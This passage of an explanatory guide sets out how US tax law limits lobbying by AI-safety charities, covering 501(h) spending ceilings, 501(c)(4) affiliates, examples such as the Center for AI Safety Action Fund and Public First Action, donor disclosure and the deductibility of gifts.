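The exception for technical advice applies only when a government body or committee asks for help in writing. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012), the request must come in the name of the committee and the answer must be available to all of its members. Neither a phone call from a senator's office nor a letter from an individual senator qualifies. One commenter on the 1988 proposal asked the IRS to accept unwritten requests and requests from individual legislators. The IRS refused in the final rules because it considered both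 conditions clear requirements of the statute. The exception can also cover advice on treaties. In one example, a State Department official asks a foundation in writing what position the United States should take in treaty negotiations, and the exception covers the foundation's answer.

The fourth exception, self-defense, lets a charity lobby legislators about measures that could affect its existence, its powers and duties, its tax exemption or the deductibility of gifts to it, and even propose such legislation. The exception does not cover laws that would only change what work the charity does in future. A foundation that had done research for a state under contract could not use the exception to ask for continued funding. Citizens for Tested AI could use it to lobby against a bill to abolish its tax exemption, but not to ask Congress to pay for AI testing research, even if it depended on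 the money.

### Twelve acts of Citizens for Tested AI

The table applies these rules to what the charity might do before, during and after its lobby day.

| Act | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A staff member briefs an aide on the risk of human extinction from AI and names no bill or proposal | Not lobbying | The briefing concerns a broad problem and no specific legislation |
| The same briefing ends with a request to co-sponsor the testing bill | Direct lobbying | It now takes a view on a specific bill |
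| Staff show aides an AI model that deceives its user, and discuss no legislation | Not lobbying | The demonstration illustrates a problem |
| A training webinar explains how Congress works and how to book a meeting, with no bill in view | Not lobbying | It refers to no specific legislation |
| A training webinar prepares volunteers to ask for support for the testing bill | Direct lobbying for members, usually grassroots for others | It encourages them to contact legislators about a bill |
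| An email asks the public to call their representatives about the bill | Grassroots lobbying | It has a bill, a view and a call to action |
| An email to the public praises the bill and names no legislator except its sponsor | Not lobbying | It does not encourage action |
| A volunteer asks a senator to support a treaty before negotiations have begun | Probably not lobbying | The treaty is not yet legislation |
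| A volunteer makes the same request during negotiations | Direct lobbying | The treaty has become legislation |
| Staff give an aide a draft bill and recommend it | Direct lobbying | A proposal counts before anyone introduces it |
| Staff send an agency detailed comments on its proposed testing rule | Not lobbying | The agency is not a legislative body |
| Staff send a committee testimony in favor of the bill on their own initiative | Direct lobbying | The committee did not request it in writing |

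The one-sentence difference between the first two rows has a much larger effect on the charity's accounts. When a communication to nonmembers has a lobbying message, every part on the "same specific subject" counts as lobbying, including the background. The Code of Federal Regulations illustrates this with a mailing about child care. Two pages describe the shortage of care, and only the third mentions a bill and asks readers to contact Congress. All three pages count as lobbying. A fourth page, which urges an agency to license providers under its existing powers, does not.

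By the same reasoning, 25 minutes on why untested AI is dangerous, followed by five minutes on the testing bill, would probably count as 30 minutes of lobbying. Time spent on an unrelated matter, such as export controls on computer chips, would not count if the speaker made no legislative request about it. The charity also has to count the cost of preparing a lobbying communication, including research, drafting and a share of overhead.

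A charity does not always have to count the cost of materials it made for another purpose as lobbying. The regulation gives the example of an organization that writes safety standards for electrical wiring. Electricians use the standards widely, and the organization sometimes lobbies states to make them law. Writing the standards is not lobbying, because their main purpose is public safety and people in the trade use them anyway. Only the cost of promoting them to legislators counts. A charity that wrote testing standards that AI companies already followed could make the same argument. A charity could also make it for a demonstration built for its public talks, though less confidently, because the regulation's example relies on real use by a profession.

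The webinar is the hardest part to classify. The regulation treats the cost of training volunteers to collect signatures for a bill as grassroots lobbying, but that example expressly disregards the rule on members. Volunteers who have already given a good deal of time are members, so preparing them to meet legislators is direct lobbying. A newcomer at her first event may not be a member, but the charity could argue that she will speak for it in Washington, so training her is part of preparing its own direct lobbying. If a communication is both direct and grassroots lobbying, the IRS treats it as grassroots unless the charity can show that its main purpose was direct lobbying.

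Volunteers who come to a meeting only to talk about the dangers of AI are most likely to end up lobbying when an aide asks which bill they would like his boss to support. If they speak for the charity and name the testing bill, they are lobbying. The exception for technical advice does not apply, because the aide asked aloud and on behalf of one legislator. A charity that wants to keep such a meeting out of its lobbying total has to prepare volunteers for that question or accept that the meeting may count.

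## The spending ceilings of the 501(h) election

Once Citizens for Tested AI knows which parts of its lobby day are lobbying, it can compare their total cost with a fixed ceiling. For a budget of $1 million, the ceiling is $175,000 a year. An $80,000 lobby day falls in the uncertain range under the substantial-part test but is well within this limit.

### Who can elect, and when

Most public charities can make the 501(h) election, but churches and private foundations cannot. Churches asked Congress to leave them out. Manny thinks they feared that if some churches accepted a limit, others would find it harder to argue that the Constitution forbids one. Courts have rejected that argument.

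A charity makes the election by filing Form 5768 with the IRS, which requires little more than the charity's address and taxpayer number. According to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, the charity can file the form at any time during the tax year. Alliance for Justice's fact sheet *Public Charities Can Lobby* explains that the election then applies from the first day of that year. Citizens for Tested AI could hold its lobby day in April, add up the costs in the fall and file in December.

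The election stays in force until the charity revokes it, and a revocation takes effect only in the following year. So although a charity can choose the spending test for a year after seeing how much lobbying it has done in that year, it has to decide to give the test up before the year begins.

An electing charity and its managers are also exempt from the section 4912 taxes on disqualifying lobbying. Yet Manny cites a count of only 12,795 charities that had made the election by the fall of 2009, less than 1.3 percent of those listed as eligible. She finds this curious because most commentators recommend the election, and she attributes the low number to the complexity of the rules.

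### The formula

The ceiling depends on exempt purpose expenditures, roughly what the charity spends on its mission in a year. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public Charity Excise Taxes* (2020), it is the sum of:

- 20 percent of the first $500,000
- 15 percent of the next $500,000
- 10 percent of the next $500,000
- 5 percent of the rest, until the ceiling reaches $1 million

The quarter available for grassroots lobbying is part of this total, not an addition to it.

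| Exempt purpose expenditures | Ceiling for all lobbying | Share of spending | Ceiling for grassroots lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | $50,000 | 20% | $12,500 |
| $1 million | $175,000 | 17.5% | $43,750 |
| $5 million | $400,000 | 8% | $100,000 |
| $17 million | $1 million | 5.9% | $250,000 |

The ceiling stops rising once a charity's annual spending reaches $17 million, so a charity that spends $100 million may spend only 1 percent of that on lobbying. The guide *501(h) Election* warns that large organizations may do better under the substantial-part test.

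Exempt purpose expenditures can be much lower than a charity's total spending. They include salaries, overhead and lobbying itself, but exclude the cost of managing an endowment, payments to outside fundraisers, and the cost of any separate fundraising unit, which can be as small as two people who spend most of their time raising money. For a building, only the yearly depreciation counts. In one of the regulation's examples, a charity that helps alcoholics spends $580,000, including $230,000 on land and a building and $35,000 on an outside fundraiser. Its exempt purpose expenditures are only $320,000, so its ceiling is $64,000, compared with $112,000 if all its spending counted.

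### What happens above the ceiling

A charity that exceeds a ceiling owes a tax of 25 percent of the excess. If it exceeds both the total and the grassroots ceiling, it pays on whichever excess is larger. A charity does not lose its exemption over a single year of excessive lobbying, but it owes the tax for any year in which it exceeds a ceiling. *501(h) Election* is therefore only partly right to list "no single-year penalty for excessive lobbying" among the benefits of electing.

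The charity loses its exemption if its total lobbying spending for the current year and the three before it exceeds 150 percent of its combined ceilings for those years. The same test applies separately to grassroots lobbying.

In an example from FindLaw's copy of the Treasury regulation, a charity exceeds its lobbying ceiling three years in a row and owes $5,000, $10,000 and $1,250 in tax. It keeps its exemption because the $420,000 it spends on lobbying over four years is less than $532,500, which is 150 percent of its combined ceilings of $355,000.

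A second charity in the regulation loses its exemption even though it never exceeds its total ceiling. It spends $470,000 on lobbying over four years, against combined ceilings of $580,000. But $220,000 of this is grassroots lobbying, which is $2,500 more than 150 percent of its combined grassroots ceilings ($217,500). A group that mainly asks the public to call Congress should therefore watch the smaller grassroots ceiling first.

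The test is more lenient for the first three years after a charity's first election. During that time, the charity passes if its lobbying spending since electing is within 150 percent of its ceilings for the same period, however much it lobbied before. A newly formed charity cannot lose its exemption based on its first year alone, but it has fewer years to average over. In one of the regulation's examples, a new charity overspends heavily from the start and loses its exemption after three years.

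According to the IRS's summary of the test, the charity's income for the whole four-year period is taxable, but under the regulation the charity loses its exemption only from the following year onward. It can later reapply, but it must show that its most recent year would have passed the test and that it will not knowingly lobby too much again.

### What a lobby day costs

The $80,000 estimate for Citizens for Tested AI's lobby day left out the event's share of overhead, such as rent and bookkeeping. Suppose that share is $8,000, and staff put in 100 working days at $300 a day, including benefits. The table assumes that the whole event concerns the testing bill, so all of its costs count as lobbying.

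| Item | Charity pays for travel | Volunteers pay for travel |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time to organize the event and attend meetings | $22,000 | $22,000 |
| Staff time to prepare and lead the training | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Flights and hotel rooms | $40,000 | $0 |
| Meeting rooms and meals | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Printing | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Share of overhead | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| 120 days of volunteers' time | $0 | $0 |
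| **Total** | **$88,000** | **$48,000** |

If the charity pays for travel, one lobby day uses about half of its $175,000 ceiling. Two would cost $176,000, which is $1,000 over the ceiling, and the charity would owe a $250 tax if it did no other lobbying and its total budget stayed the same. If volunteers pay for their own travel, it can hold three lobby days for $144,000.

Most of this is direct lobbying, but a small part may fall under the grassroots ceiling. For example, if a quarter of the volunteers do not yet count as members, the IRS might treat $2,000 of the training cost as grassroots lobbying.

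A charity can count less of the travel cost as lobbying if the trip also has another purpose. Alliance for Justice gives the example of a director who spends three days at an educational conference in Washington and a fourth day lobbying. Counting a quarter of her travel costs is usually appropriate. If Citizens for Tested AI held two days of talks about AI policy before its training day and lobby day, and the speakers did not discuss the bill, it could probably count about half of the travel. The talks would have to be worth attending for their own sake, because an IRS agent would be skeptical of a conference held only to reduce the share of travel counted as lobbying.

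### Why volunteers stretch the ceiling

The volunteers' 120 days would cost $36,000 at the staff's rate of $300 a day, but unpaid time doesn't count toward an electing charity's lobbying spending.

Under the regulation, this rule applies even to a charity that has reached its spending ceilings. In another of FindLaw's examples, a charity with $500,000 of exempt purpose expenditures spends $75,000 on direct lobbying and $25,000 on grassroots lobbying, the most its ceilings allow. Many unpaid volunteers also lobby substantially on its behalf, but the charity owes no tax and keeps its exemption.

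The volunteers in that example receive no reimbursement. If a charity repays a volunteer's train fare, the fare counts toward the spending ceiling, but her time still does not. The IRS refers to "bona fide" volunteers, so a charity would take a risk if it asked paid employees to lobby on weekends and called them volunteers.

Someone also has to recruit and train volunteers, and the cost counts toward the ceiling if that person is an employee. Once volunteers pay for their own travel, staff time is the largest item in the table. Using volunteers therefore lowers the cost of each meeting, but a lobby day still costs the organization money.

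### The ceiling of a small group

PauseAI US reported expenses of about $249,000 for 2024. If all of these had been exempt purpose expenditures and the group had made the election, its ceilings would have been about $49,800 for all lobbying and $12,450 for grassroots lobbying. This calculation does not show how much the group lobbied or which test applied to it. A filing such as Form 5768 would be needed to confirm that it made the election.

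For a group of this size, the total depends mostly on how employees spend their time. In a late 2024 fundraising appeal, PauseAI US budgeted $260,000 a year for salaries, about $24,000 for operating costs and $7,500 to $15,000 for events.

Suppose a charity with the same $249,000 in expenses hires a lobbyist for $70,000 a year. Payroll taxes and benefits add 15 percent, bringing her cost to $80,500. If she does nothing but lobby, the charity exceeds its ceiling by $30,700 and owes $7,675 in tax. Her cost is also about 162 percent of the ceiling, so the charity would eventually lose its exemption if this continued. It would have to spend at least $402,500 a year for her full cost to fit under the ceiling.

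Much of a lobbyist's work does not count as lobbying under the 501(h) rules. The charity would stay within its ceiling if its lobbyist spent no more than about 60 percent of her time on lobbying and it had no other lobbying costs. It would need good time records to prove this.

Software can also use up the grassroots ceiling quickly. PauseAI US has tried to raise $10,000 for two years' use of a program that helps people call their elected officials. A similar program would cost the hypothetical charity $5,000 a year. If the charity used it only to urge the public to call about bills, that spending would take up 40 percent of its grassroots ceiling.

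### Whose spending counts together

Because the formula allows 20 percent of the first $500,000, a large charity could raise its total lobbying limit by splitting up. A charity that spends $5 million may spend up to $400,000 of it on lobbying, while ten charities that spend $500,000 each may spend up to $100,000 each, or $1 million in total.

To prevent this, the rules treat affiliated charities as one organization if at least one of them has made the election. Charities are affiliated if one can control what another does about legislation, either through its board or through its founding documents. Having that power is enough, even if nobody uses it. In an example in the Code of Federal Regulations, two charities are affiliated because one's founding documents let the other veto its positions on bills. A charity that merely chooses to adopt another's positions is not affiliated with it.

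If Citizens for Tested AI set up a sister charity in California, and three of the sister's five directors also sat on the board of Citizens for Tested AI, the two charities would share a single spending ceiling. If ten organizations each appointed one of the new charity's ten directors instead, none would control it through its board, because holding less than 15 percent of the seats does not count as control.

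Affiliation also exposes charities to one another's mistakes. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations, gives an example in which a group owes $30,000 in tax for one year, of which one member pays $24,000 and another $6,000. Over four years the group spends $540,000 on lobbying, more than the $532,500 it could spend without losing exemption. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), the test uses the group's combined spending and failing it affects every member that made the election, so a charity that lobbied very little could lose its exemption because its affiliate lobbied too much.

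A 501(c)(4) organization is never part of such a group, even if it controls the group's charities. Its lobbying therefore does not count toward the group's ceiling.

Fiscal sponsorship, in which a charity receives deductible gifts on behalf of a project without charitable status, raises a similar question. Before PauseAI US obtained its own status, its donors were, in legal terms, giving to the charity behind the funding platform Manifund, which charged a 5 percent fee.

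If a project is legally part of its sponsor, its lobbying counts as the sponsor's. Ten such projects under one sponsor, each spending $500,000, share a lobbying ceiling of $400,000 if the sponsor spends nothing else. A project can't calculate its share from its own budget, so it should ask the sponsor for a written allowance before planning a lobby day.

If the project is a separate organization and the sponsor funds it with a grant, the grant counts as the sponsor's own lobbying if the sponsor earmarks it for lobbying. An unrestricted grant to an organization that is not a 501(c)(3) charity also counts, up to the amount the recipient spends on lobbying. If a sponsor gives such a group $100,000 and the group spends $40,000 on lobbying, the sponsor must count $40,000. The sponsor can avoid this by limiting the grant to a specific project that involves no lobbying and keeping records of how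 the group used the money.

Manifold for Charity, the organization behind Manifund, reported a $100,000 grant to PauseAI US in 2024, according to Grantable's *Pauseai Us*, a profile based on tax filings. This appears to be the grant arrangement, but only the agreement between the two organizations could show how the rules applied.

### Should Congress raise the ceilings?

The $1 million cap has not changed since 1976. Manny calculated in 2012 that adjusting it for inflation would have raised it to about $4 million. The thresholds in the formula have not risen either, which limits charities much too small to reach the cap. If the thresholds had also quadrupled, a charity that spends $2 million could put $400,000 into lobbying instead of $250,000.

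If Congress will not abolish the limits, Manny would prefer a constant percentage with no cap. Congress considered a similar rule in 1972, in a bill that would have let charities spend 20 percent of their budgets on lobbying, including 5 percent on grassroots lobbying. Edwin Cohen, a Treasury official, objected that this would permit at least $1.5 billion of grassroots lobbying, and the Treasury worried about "slush funds". The bill's sponsors responded the next year with percentages that decline as a charity grows.

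Manny considers these fears vague and finds no recorded reason for the figures Congress chose. But the worry about size is reasonable, since any constant percentage would let the largest charities spend huge sums of largely tax-deductible money on lobbying. Adjusting the cap and thresholds for inflation is easier to defend, because it would restore the 1976 compromise instead of replacing it.

There is also a good case for ending the separate grassroots ceiling. The staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation recommended this in 2001 and saw no significant policy reason for the ceiling. Bills in both chambers would have removed it in 2003 but failed for unrelated reasons. Manny adds that reaching the public can cost more than meeting legislators, and that a public charity ought to be in touch with the public. Opponents could object that donors would use deductible gifts to buy political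 advertising, but the overall ceiling would still limit how much they could buy. A charity with $249,000 in expenses could spend up to $49,800 on appeals to the public instead of $12,450, but its total lobbying spending would still be limited to $49,800.

The tax section of the American Bar Association has proposed dropping the rule on affiliated charities, which it called a "trap for the unwary". Dropping the rule would make sense only if Congress also set the ceiling at a constant percentage of a charity's spending, with no cap. Otherwise large charities could split up to get around the limits.

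Manny argues that email, social media and volunteers have made the ceilings almost useless for restraining a well-advised charity. She accepts, though, that the ceilings still cover employees' time, which is most of what a small group spends on lobbying. Higher ceilings would therefore matter more to groups that hire lobbyists than to groups that rely on volunteers.

Finally, she proposes making the spending test the default. Charities that have never heard of Form 5768 would then get a clear limit. Some large charities would be worse off under the $1 million cap, but Congress could let them choose the old test. A small charity that wants to hold a lobby day can file the form now rather than wait for this reform.

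## Lobbying through a 501(c)(4) organization

A group that wants to spend more on lobbying than 501(h) allows can move its lobbying into a 501(c)(4) organization, which has no such limit. Ban Frontier AI, which can achieve its aim only through legislation, could be a 501(c)(4) from the start. Citizens for Tested AI would more likely remain a charity and set up a 501(c)(4) affiliate.

### Why the lobbying has no ceiling

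The tax code requires a social welfare organization to operate "exclusively" for social welfare. Under Treasury regulations, this means "primarily", so the organization must mainly promote the common good of its community. Chung points out that an action organization can also qualify under these regulations. Lobbying for a law that serves the organization's purpose therefore counts as social welfare work, and the organization may do it without limit.

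A 501(c)(4) organization's work has to benefit the public. In 2024 a federal appeals court refused 501(c)(4) status to Memorial Hermann Accountable Care Organization because it benefited health care providers and insurers, according to the law firm Steptoe. A group that lobbied mainly to win contracts for one AI testing company would have the same problem. It would be much safer if it accepted the company's money but lobbied for rules that protect everyone.

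A new 501(c)(4) organization must notify the IRS within 60 days of forming by filing Form 8976, which costs $50. The penalty for filing late is $20 a day, up to $5,000. The IRS acknowledges the notice without deciding whether the organization qualifies for 501(c)(4) status. An organization that wants a decision can apply for one on Form 1024-A. This application is optional, whereas most new charities must apply for their status.

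### The limit on campaigning for candidates

Supporting or opposing candidates does not count as social welfare. A 501(c)(4) organization may do it, but not as its primary activity.

Nobody knows exactly where that limit lies. Steptoe reports that the IRS has previously indicated a maximum of 50 percent of an organization's activities, while others recommend 30 or 40 percent. According to Chung, the IRS considers the time of employees and volunteers as well as spending, so a group that spent little on candidates could still exceed the limit if it sent most of its volunteers to knock on doors for them.

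The IRS proposed clearer rules in 2013, received a record number of comments and never finished them. Congress has since barred the agency from spending money on new rules. In September 2025 a federal district judge ruled in *Freedom Path v. IRS* that the existing standard was unconstitutionally vague, though the ruling covers only Freedom Path. The Memorial Hermann decision could make the limit stricter, because the judges asked whether the organization had any substantial purpose other than social welfare. Chung notes that courts have often treated this test and the "primarily" test as interchangeable. Because the law is unsettled, a cautious group would keep its campaigning well below half of its activity.

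A 501(c)(4) organization that spends money on election campaigns may also owe tax. The tax is 21 percent of its net investment income or its campaign spending, whichever is smaller. A group with $10,000 of net investment income that spent $500,000 on candidates would owe about $2,100.

Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) organization that two former members of Congress launched in late 2025, works close to this boundary. It lobbies for AI safeguards and supports three super PACs, which are committees that may spend unlimited amounts on election ads but must disclose their donors. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million, and many news outlets assumed the money would pay for election ads.

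Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* corrected that assumption by reporting that Anthropic had barred Public First Action from using the gift to influence federal elections. Anthropic disclosed this only after a reporter asked about the law against political contributions by government contractors. In July, Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million and said that Public First Action could not spend either gift on election campaigns at any level of government.

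Public First Action can still spend Anthropic's money on lobbying, public education and issue advertisements. In one advertising campaign, it told viewers that New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asked them to urge him to support AI safeguards. Transformer is probably too relaxed in suggesting that this may not be political activity under IRS rules because it does not tell people how to vote. Chung writes that the IRS considers factors such as whether an advertisement names a candidate, approves of the candidate's positions or runs close to an election, and this one named and praised a congressman in an election year.

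The restriction may also let Public First Action spend more of its other donors' money on candidates. If it spends all $40 million from Anthropic on social welfare, it could spend almost $40 million from other donors on campaigns before they reached 50 percent of its spending. With a limit of 40 percent it could spend about $26.7 million, and with 30 percent about $17.1 million. These limits could matter because Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*.

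### Setting up a charity and an affiliate

Suppose Citizens for Tested AI creates an affiliate called Tested AI Action. The charity's lawyer incorporates the affiliate separately, obtains a taxpayer number for it and files Form 8976. The affiliate opens its own bank account and keeps its own books.

The charity can appoint the affiliate's whole board, and the same people can serve on both boards. Justice Blackmun considered the lobbying limit constitutional because charities can have this control. Each board should still meet separately, approve its own budget and keep its own minutes. It helps if at least one director serves only the affiliate, because that director has a reason to question what the affiliate pays the charity.

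The two organizations can share employees if each pays for the work it receives. Suppose a policy adviser costs the charity $300 a day, including benefits. In April she records 12 days on the testing bill and eight on public talks. Tested AI Action pays the charity $3,600 for the 12 days, plus a share of overhead. She should fill in her time sheets as she works, because an estimate made in December would be hard to defend in an audit.

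The affiliate also pays the charity a fair price for anything else it uses. If it occupies a quarter of an office that rents for $4,000 a month, it pays $1,000. It pays what an unrelated nonprofit would pay for the charity's mailing list. Steptoe advises affiliated organizations to put these arrangements in a cost-sharing agreement and review it. The affiliate may overpay or lend the charity its own equipment for free, because the lobbying limit restricts subsidies only from the charity to the affiliate.

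The charity can openly subsidize the affiliate with a grant. The rules are the same as for a fiscal sponsor's grant to a separate organization. The charity can therefore keep the grant out of its lobbying total by limiting it to a project that involves no lobbying.

If the grant is unrestricted, the charity must count it as grassroots lobbying up to the amount the affiliate spends on grassroots lobbying, then count any remainder as direct lobbying up to the amount the affiliate spends on that. Suppose Citizens for Tested AI gives its affiliate an unrestricted $60,000 grant, and the affiliate spends $50,000 on asking the public to call Congress and more than $10,000 on direct lobbying. The charity must count $50,000 as grassroots lobbying and $10,000 as direct lobbying. The total is far below the charity's $175,000 ceiling, but the grassroots amount exceeds the $43,750 grassroots ceiling by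 $6,250, so the charity owes about $1,560 in tax.

A charity that has not made the 501(h) election has less certainty. Chung notes that the IRS may treat a gift to an organization that lobbies, or even a loan on favorable terms, as lobbying by the charity.

### One lobby day with two payers

In January, Citizens for Tested AI invites its supporters to two days of talks in Washington in April. The invitation does not mention a bill. Tested AI Action rents the mailing list and sends an email under its own name, asking people to stay two more days and lobby for the testing bill.

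On Friday and Saturday, the charity's speakers explain how AI systems can deceive the people who test them, and a critic argues that outside tests would miss the worst dangers. On Sunday, Tested AI Action takes over, explains the bill and rehearses the meetings. On Monday, the volunteers introduce themselves at the Capitol as supporters of Tested AI Action and leave a handout with its name on it. Tested AI Action also sends the follow-up letters.

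The two extra days raise the cost of flights and hotel rooms from $40,000 to $52,000.

| Item | Charity pays | Affiliate pays |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | $9,000 | $30,000 |
| Flights and hotel rooms | $26,000 | $26,000 |
| Meeting rooms and meals | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Printing | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Share of overhead | $3,000 | $8,000 |
| **Total** | **$47,000** | **$74,000** |

If the charity employs all the staff, the affiliate reimburses it $38,000 for their time and the overhead. The charity then has no lobbying to count toward its limit.

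The treatment of travel costs is the weakest part of this division. Splitting fares evenly is reasonable for people who attend all four days, but the affiliate should pay the whole fare of anyone who arrives on Saturday night. If most of the volunteers would not have come for the talks alone, a cautious lawyer would have the affiliate pay for everyone's flights.

### Mistakes that undo the separation

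Some mistakes only use up part of the charity's lobbying limit. If a speaker on Saturday ends by urging the audience to ask Congress for the testing bill, the cost of that session counts as lobbying by the charity. So does a $20,000 hotel bill that the charity pays because Tested AI Action is short of money. Letting the affiliate use the mailing list for free is also a subsidy, worth whatever the affiliate should have paid. Citizens for Tested AI could fit any of these amounts within its $175,000 limit, provided it noticed and reported them.

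Poor records could even lead the IRS to count all of Tested AI Action's lobbying as the charity's. If the affiliate has no money of its own, its board never meets, and its volunteers tell aides that they represent the charity, the IRS could argue that the affiliate exists only on paper.

Election work carries the most risk, because a charity may do none. Tested AI Action could endorse a senator, but it could not announce the endorsement at the charity's events or in the charity's newsletter. According to Chung, the charity could lose its tax exemption over any amount of campaigning. It could also owe a tax of 10 percent of what it spent, and a further 100 percent if it did not correct the mistake in time.

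Charities often worry about linking to the website of a related 501(c)(4) organization. In 2008 the IRS told its agents not to pursue cases about links to the related organization's home page. That instruction covers the home page, so a charity should not link directly to a page of endorsements.

### The Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund

The Center for AI Safety is a San Francisco charity that researches the risks of AI. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) organization, began in July 2023. On its website, the fund says it brings together lawmakers, business leaders and engineers, and educates policymakers about AI safety and national security.

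The Action Fund started small, taking in $718,870 in 2023 and spending $139,139, including $16,415 on legal fees, according to tax data republished by Intellispect. Its unpaid president, Dan Hendrycks, who also runs the charity, worked about five hours a week for it, and its unpaid secretary worked 15. If a charity pays people for hours they work for its affiliate, the affiliate should reimburse it, but the affiliate owes the charity nothing for work they do in their own time. The tax data do not show whether the charity paid for these hours.

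A year later, the Action Fund was lobbying on a large scale. It reported revenue of $3,577,153 and expenses of $2,394,762 for 2024, according to Siviq, which republishes tax filings. It had four employees and paid outside lobbyists $501,237. It co-sponsored California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the most powerful AI models. The governor vetoed the bill. The Action Fund reported that it did not campaign for candidates.

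An electing charity that spent the same $2.39 million on its mission would have had a lobbying ceiling of about $270,000. The fees to outside lobbyists, not counting staff time, were almost twice that. A charity that lobbied at this rate for four years would have lost its exemption.

The Center for AI Safety itself could spend more on lobbying because it is larger. Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc* gives its 2024 operating budget as $7.2 million. If it had made the 501(h) election and the whole budget had counted as exempt purpose expenditures, its lobbying limit would have been about $510,000. Paying the outside lobbyists would have left less than $10,000 of that for lobbying by employees.

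The filings leave the legal relationship between the two groups unclear. The Action Fund reported two voting directors, one of them independent, and answered no when asked whether it had a related organization. The form defines related organizations mainly by control, and two groups can share a name and a leader without either controlling the other. But the Action Fund also reported that auditors had included it in consolidated accounts, which normally combine organizations under common control.

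The Action Fund also received $98,798 in donated services and facilities in 2024. Siviq's data do not name the donor. Free advice from a law firm would not affect any charity's lobbying limit, but a charity that lent the Action Fund offices or employees might have to count their value as lobbying.

### When a second organization is worth its cost

The Action Fund's legal fees rose to $476,914 in 2024, a fifth of its expenses. It assigned all but $22,273 of those fees to its programs, so most of the money was probably not spent on keeping two organizations separate. The remaining $22,273, plus $15,222 for accounting and $7,208 for insurance, comes to about $45,000, which is a better guide to the basic cost of running a separate organization of this size.

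For Citizens for Tested AI, a $45,000 affiliate would cost about half as much as its $88,000 lobby day, which already fits under its lobbying ceiling. Even if a small affiliate cost only $15,000 a year, the charity would be paying for freedom to lobby that it does not need. It would also have to raise $74,000 from donors who could not deduct their gifts, some of whom would otherwise have given to the charity.

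A 501(c)(4) affiliate is worth setting up when a charity wants to hold several lobby days a year, hire full-time lobbyists or support candidates. It also suits a group that does real educational work but wants to campaign for a ban, because the charity can publish balanced research while the affiliate lobbies for the ban. The charity would still need a purpose broader than the ban.

Raising money for an affiliated 501(c)(4) can be hard, as the Center for AI Safety's finances suggest. The charity took in $10.2 million in 2024, nearly three times as much as its affiliate, the Action Fund. One foundation, Good Ventures, gave the charity $9.2 million in 2023, according to Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*. Foundations owe tax on money they spend on lobbying, so an affiliate cannot count on the same funders.

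### Should donors be able to stay hidden?

A 501(c)(4) organization does not have to tell the public who funds it. Since 2020 it has not had to name its donors in its annual IRS return either, although it must report the size of large gifts and keep the donors' names in case the IRS asks. Critics call such groups "dark money" organizations when they spend on elections. Campaign Legal Center argues in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) that this kind of spending shapes who can run for office and which policies they support once elected.

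People who follow AI safety closely have made this criticism of Public First Action. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculated that the organization had given its super PACs at least $5.5 million from donors it would not name. Because of the restriction, the money could not have come from Anthropic. Transformer found the secrecy ironic in a group that lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue. The main super PAC on the other side, Leading the Future, named its donors, though it also funds a 501(c)(4) organization that does not.

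Super PACs must disclose their donors so that voters can see who is trying to influence them. Passing money through a 501(c)(4) organization defeats that purpose, even though the practice is standard. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher who gave $500,000 directly to one of Public First Action's super PACs and was named as a result, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". The public also learned of a $1 million gift from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

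The case for donor privacy is stronger when donations pay for lobbying or education. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the civil rights group's membership list, because members whose names had become public had lost jobs and faced threats. In 2021 the Court struck down a California rule that required charities to give the state the names of their major donors. An engineer at an AI company who gives $500 to a group that wants to halt her employer's work has good reason to fear losing her job if her name is published.

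Public charities do not have to reveal their donors to the public either, so the public would learn no more about who funded Citizens for Tested AI's lobby day if the group paid for it directly instead of through an affiliate. Unlike a charity, a 501(c)(4) organization can use anonymous money to help elect candidates.

Congress could limit anonymous election spending by requiring a 501(c)(4) organization to name anyone whose large gift it passes to a super PAC. A donor could still give $500 toward a lobby day privately, but the people behind Public First Action's $5.5 million would have to give openly or keep their money out of elections. Some would probably stop giving, which would leave groups that favor AI safeguards with less to spend against Leading the Future. That would hurt their cause, but voters' interest in knowing who is paying to influence their choice matters more.

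## Who may pay for lobbying: deductions, foundations and donor-advised funds

A gift to a charity usually costs the donor less than an equal gift to a 501(c)(4) organization, because she can deduct it. The difference depends on her income, what she gives and how much else she gives that year. Private foundations and donor-advised funds are more constrained, because the law limits what their money may pay for.

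### Two gifts at the same personal cost

The deduction rules changed for 2026. Most Americans take the standard deduction, a fixed amount, instead of itemizing, which means listing individual deductions. They can now also deduct up to $1,000 of cash gifts to charity, or $2,000 for a married couple, according to the IRS's *Form 1040-ES* (2026). People who itemize can deduct only the part of their giving that exceeds 0.5 percent of their adjusted gross income. This floor applies to every kind of charitable gift, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *New Limitations on Charitable Deductions Take Effect in 2026* (2025). For taxpayers in the top bracket, a deducted dollar now saves at most 35 cents instead of 37, according to the Council on Foundations' *One, Big, Beautiful Bill*.

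The table shows how much each of four donors could give to a 501(c)(4) organization at the same cost, after federal tax, as a charitable gift. The first donor is an example from the University of Florida guide *New Rules for Charitable Tax Deductions* (UF/IFAS, 2026). The last column shows how much more good each dollar must do at the 501(c)(4) organization for the two gifts to do equal good.

| Donor | Gift to a charity | Tax saved | Gift to a 501(c)(4) at the same cost | Extra good needed per dollar |
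|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couple in the 22% bracket, standard deduction | $2,000 | $440 | $1,560 | 28% |
| Single itemizer with $250,000 of income, 32% bracket | $10,000 | $2,800 | $7,200 | 39% |
| Single itemizer with $3 million of income, no other gifts | $15,000 | $0 | $15,000 | 0% |
| Single itemizer with $5 million of income, no other gifts | $1,000,000 | $341,250 | $658,750 | 52% |

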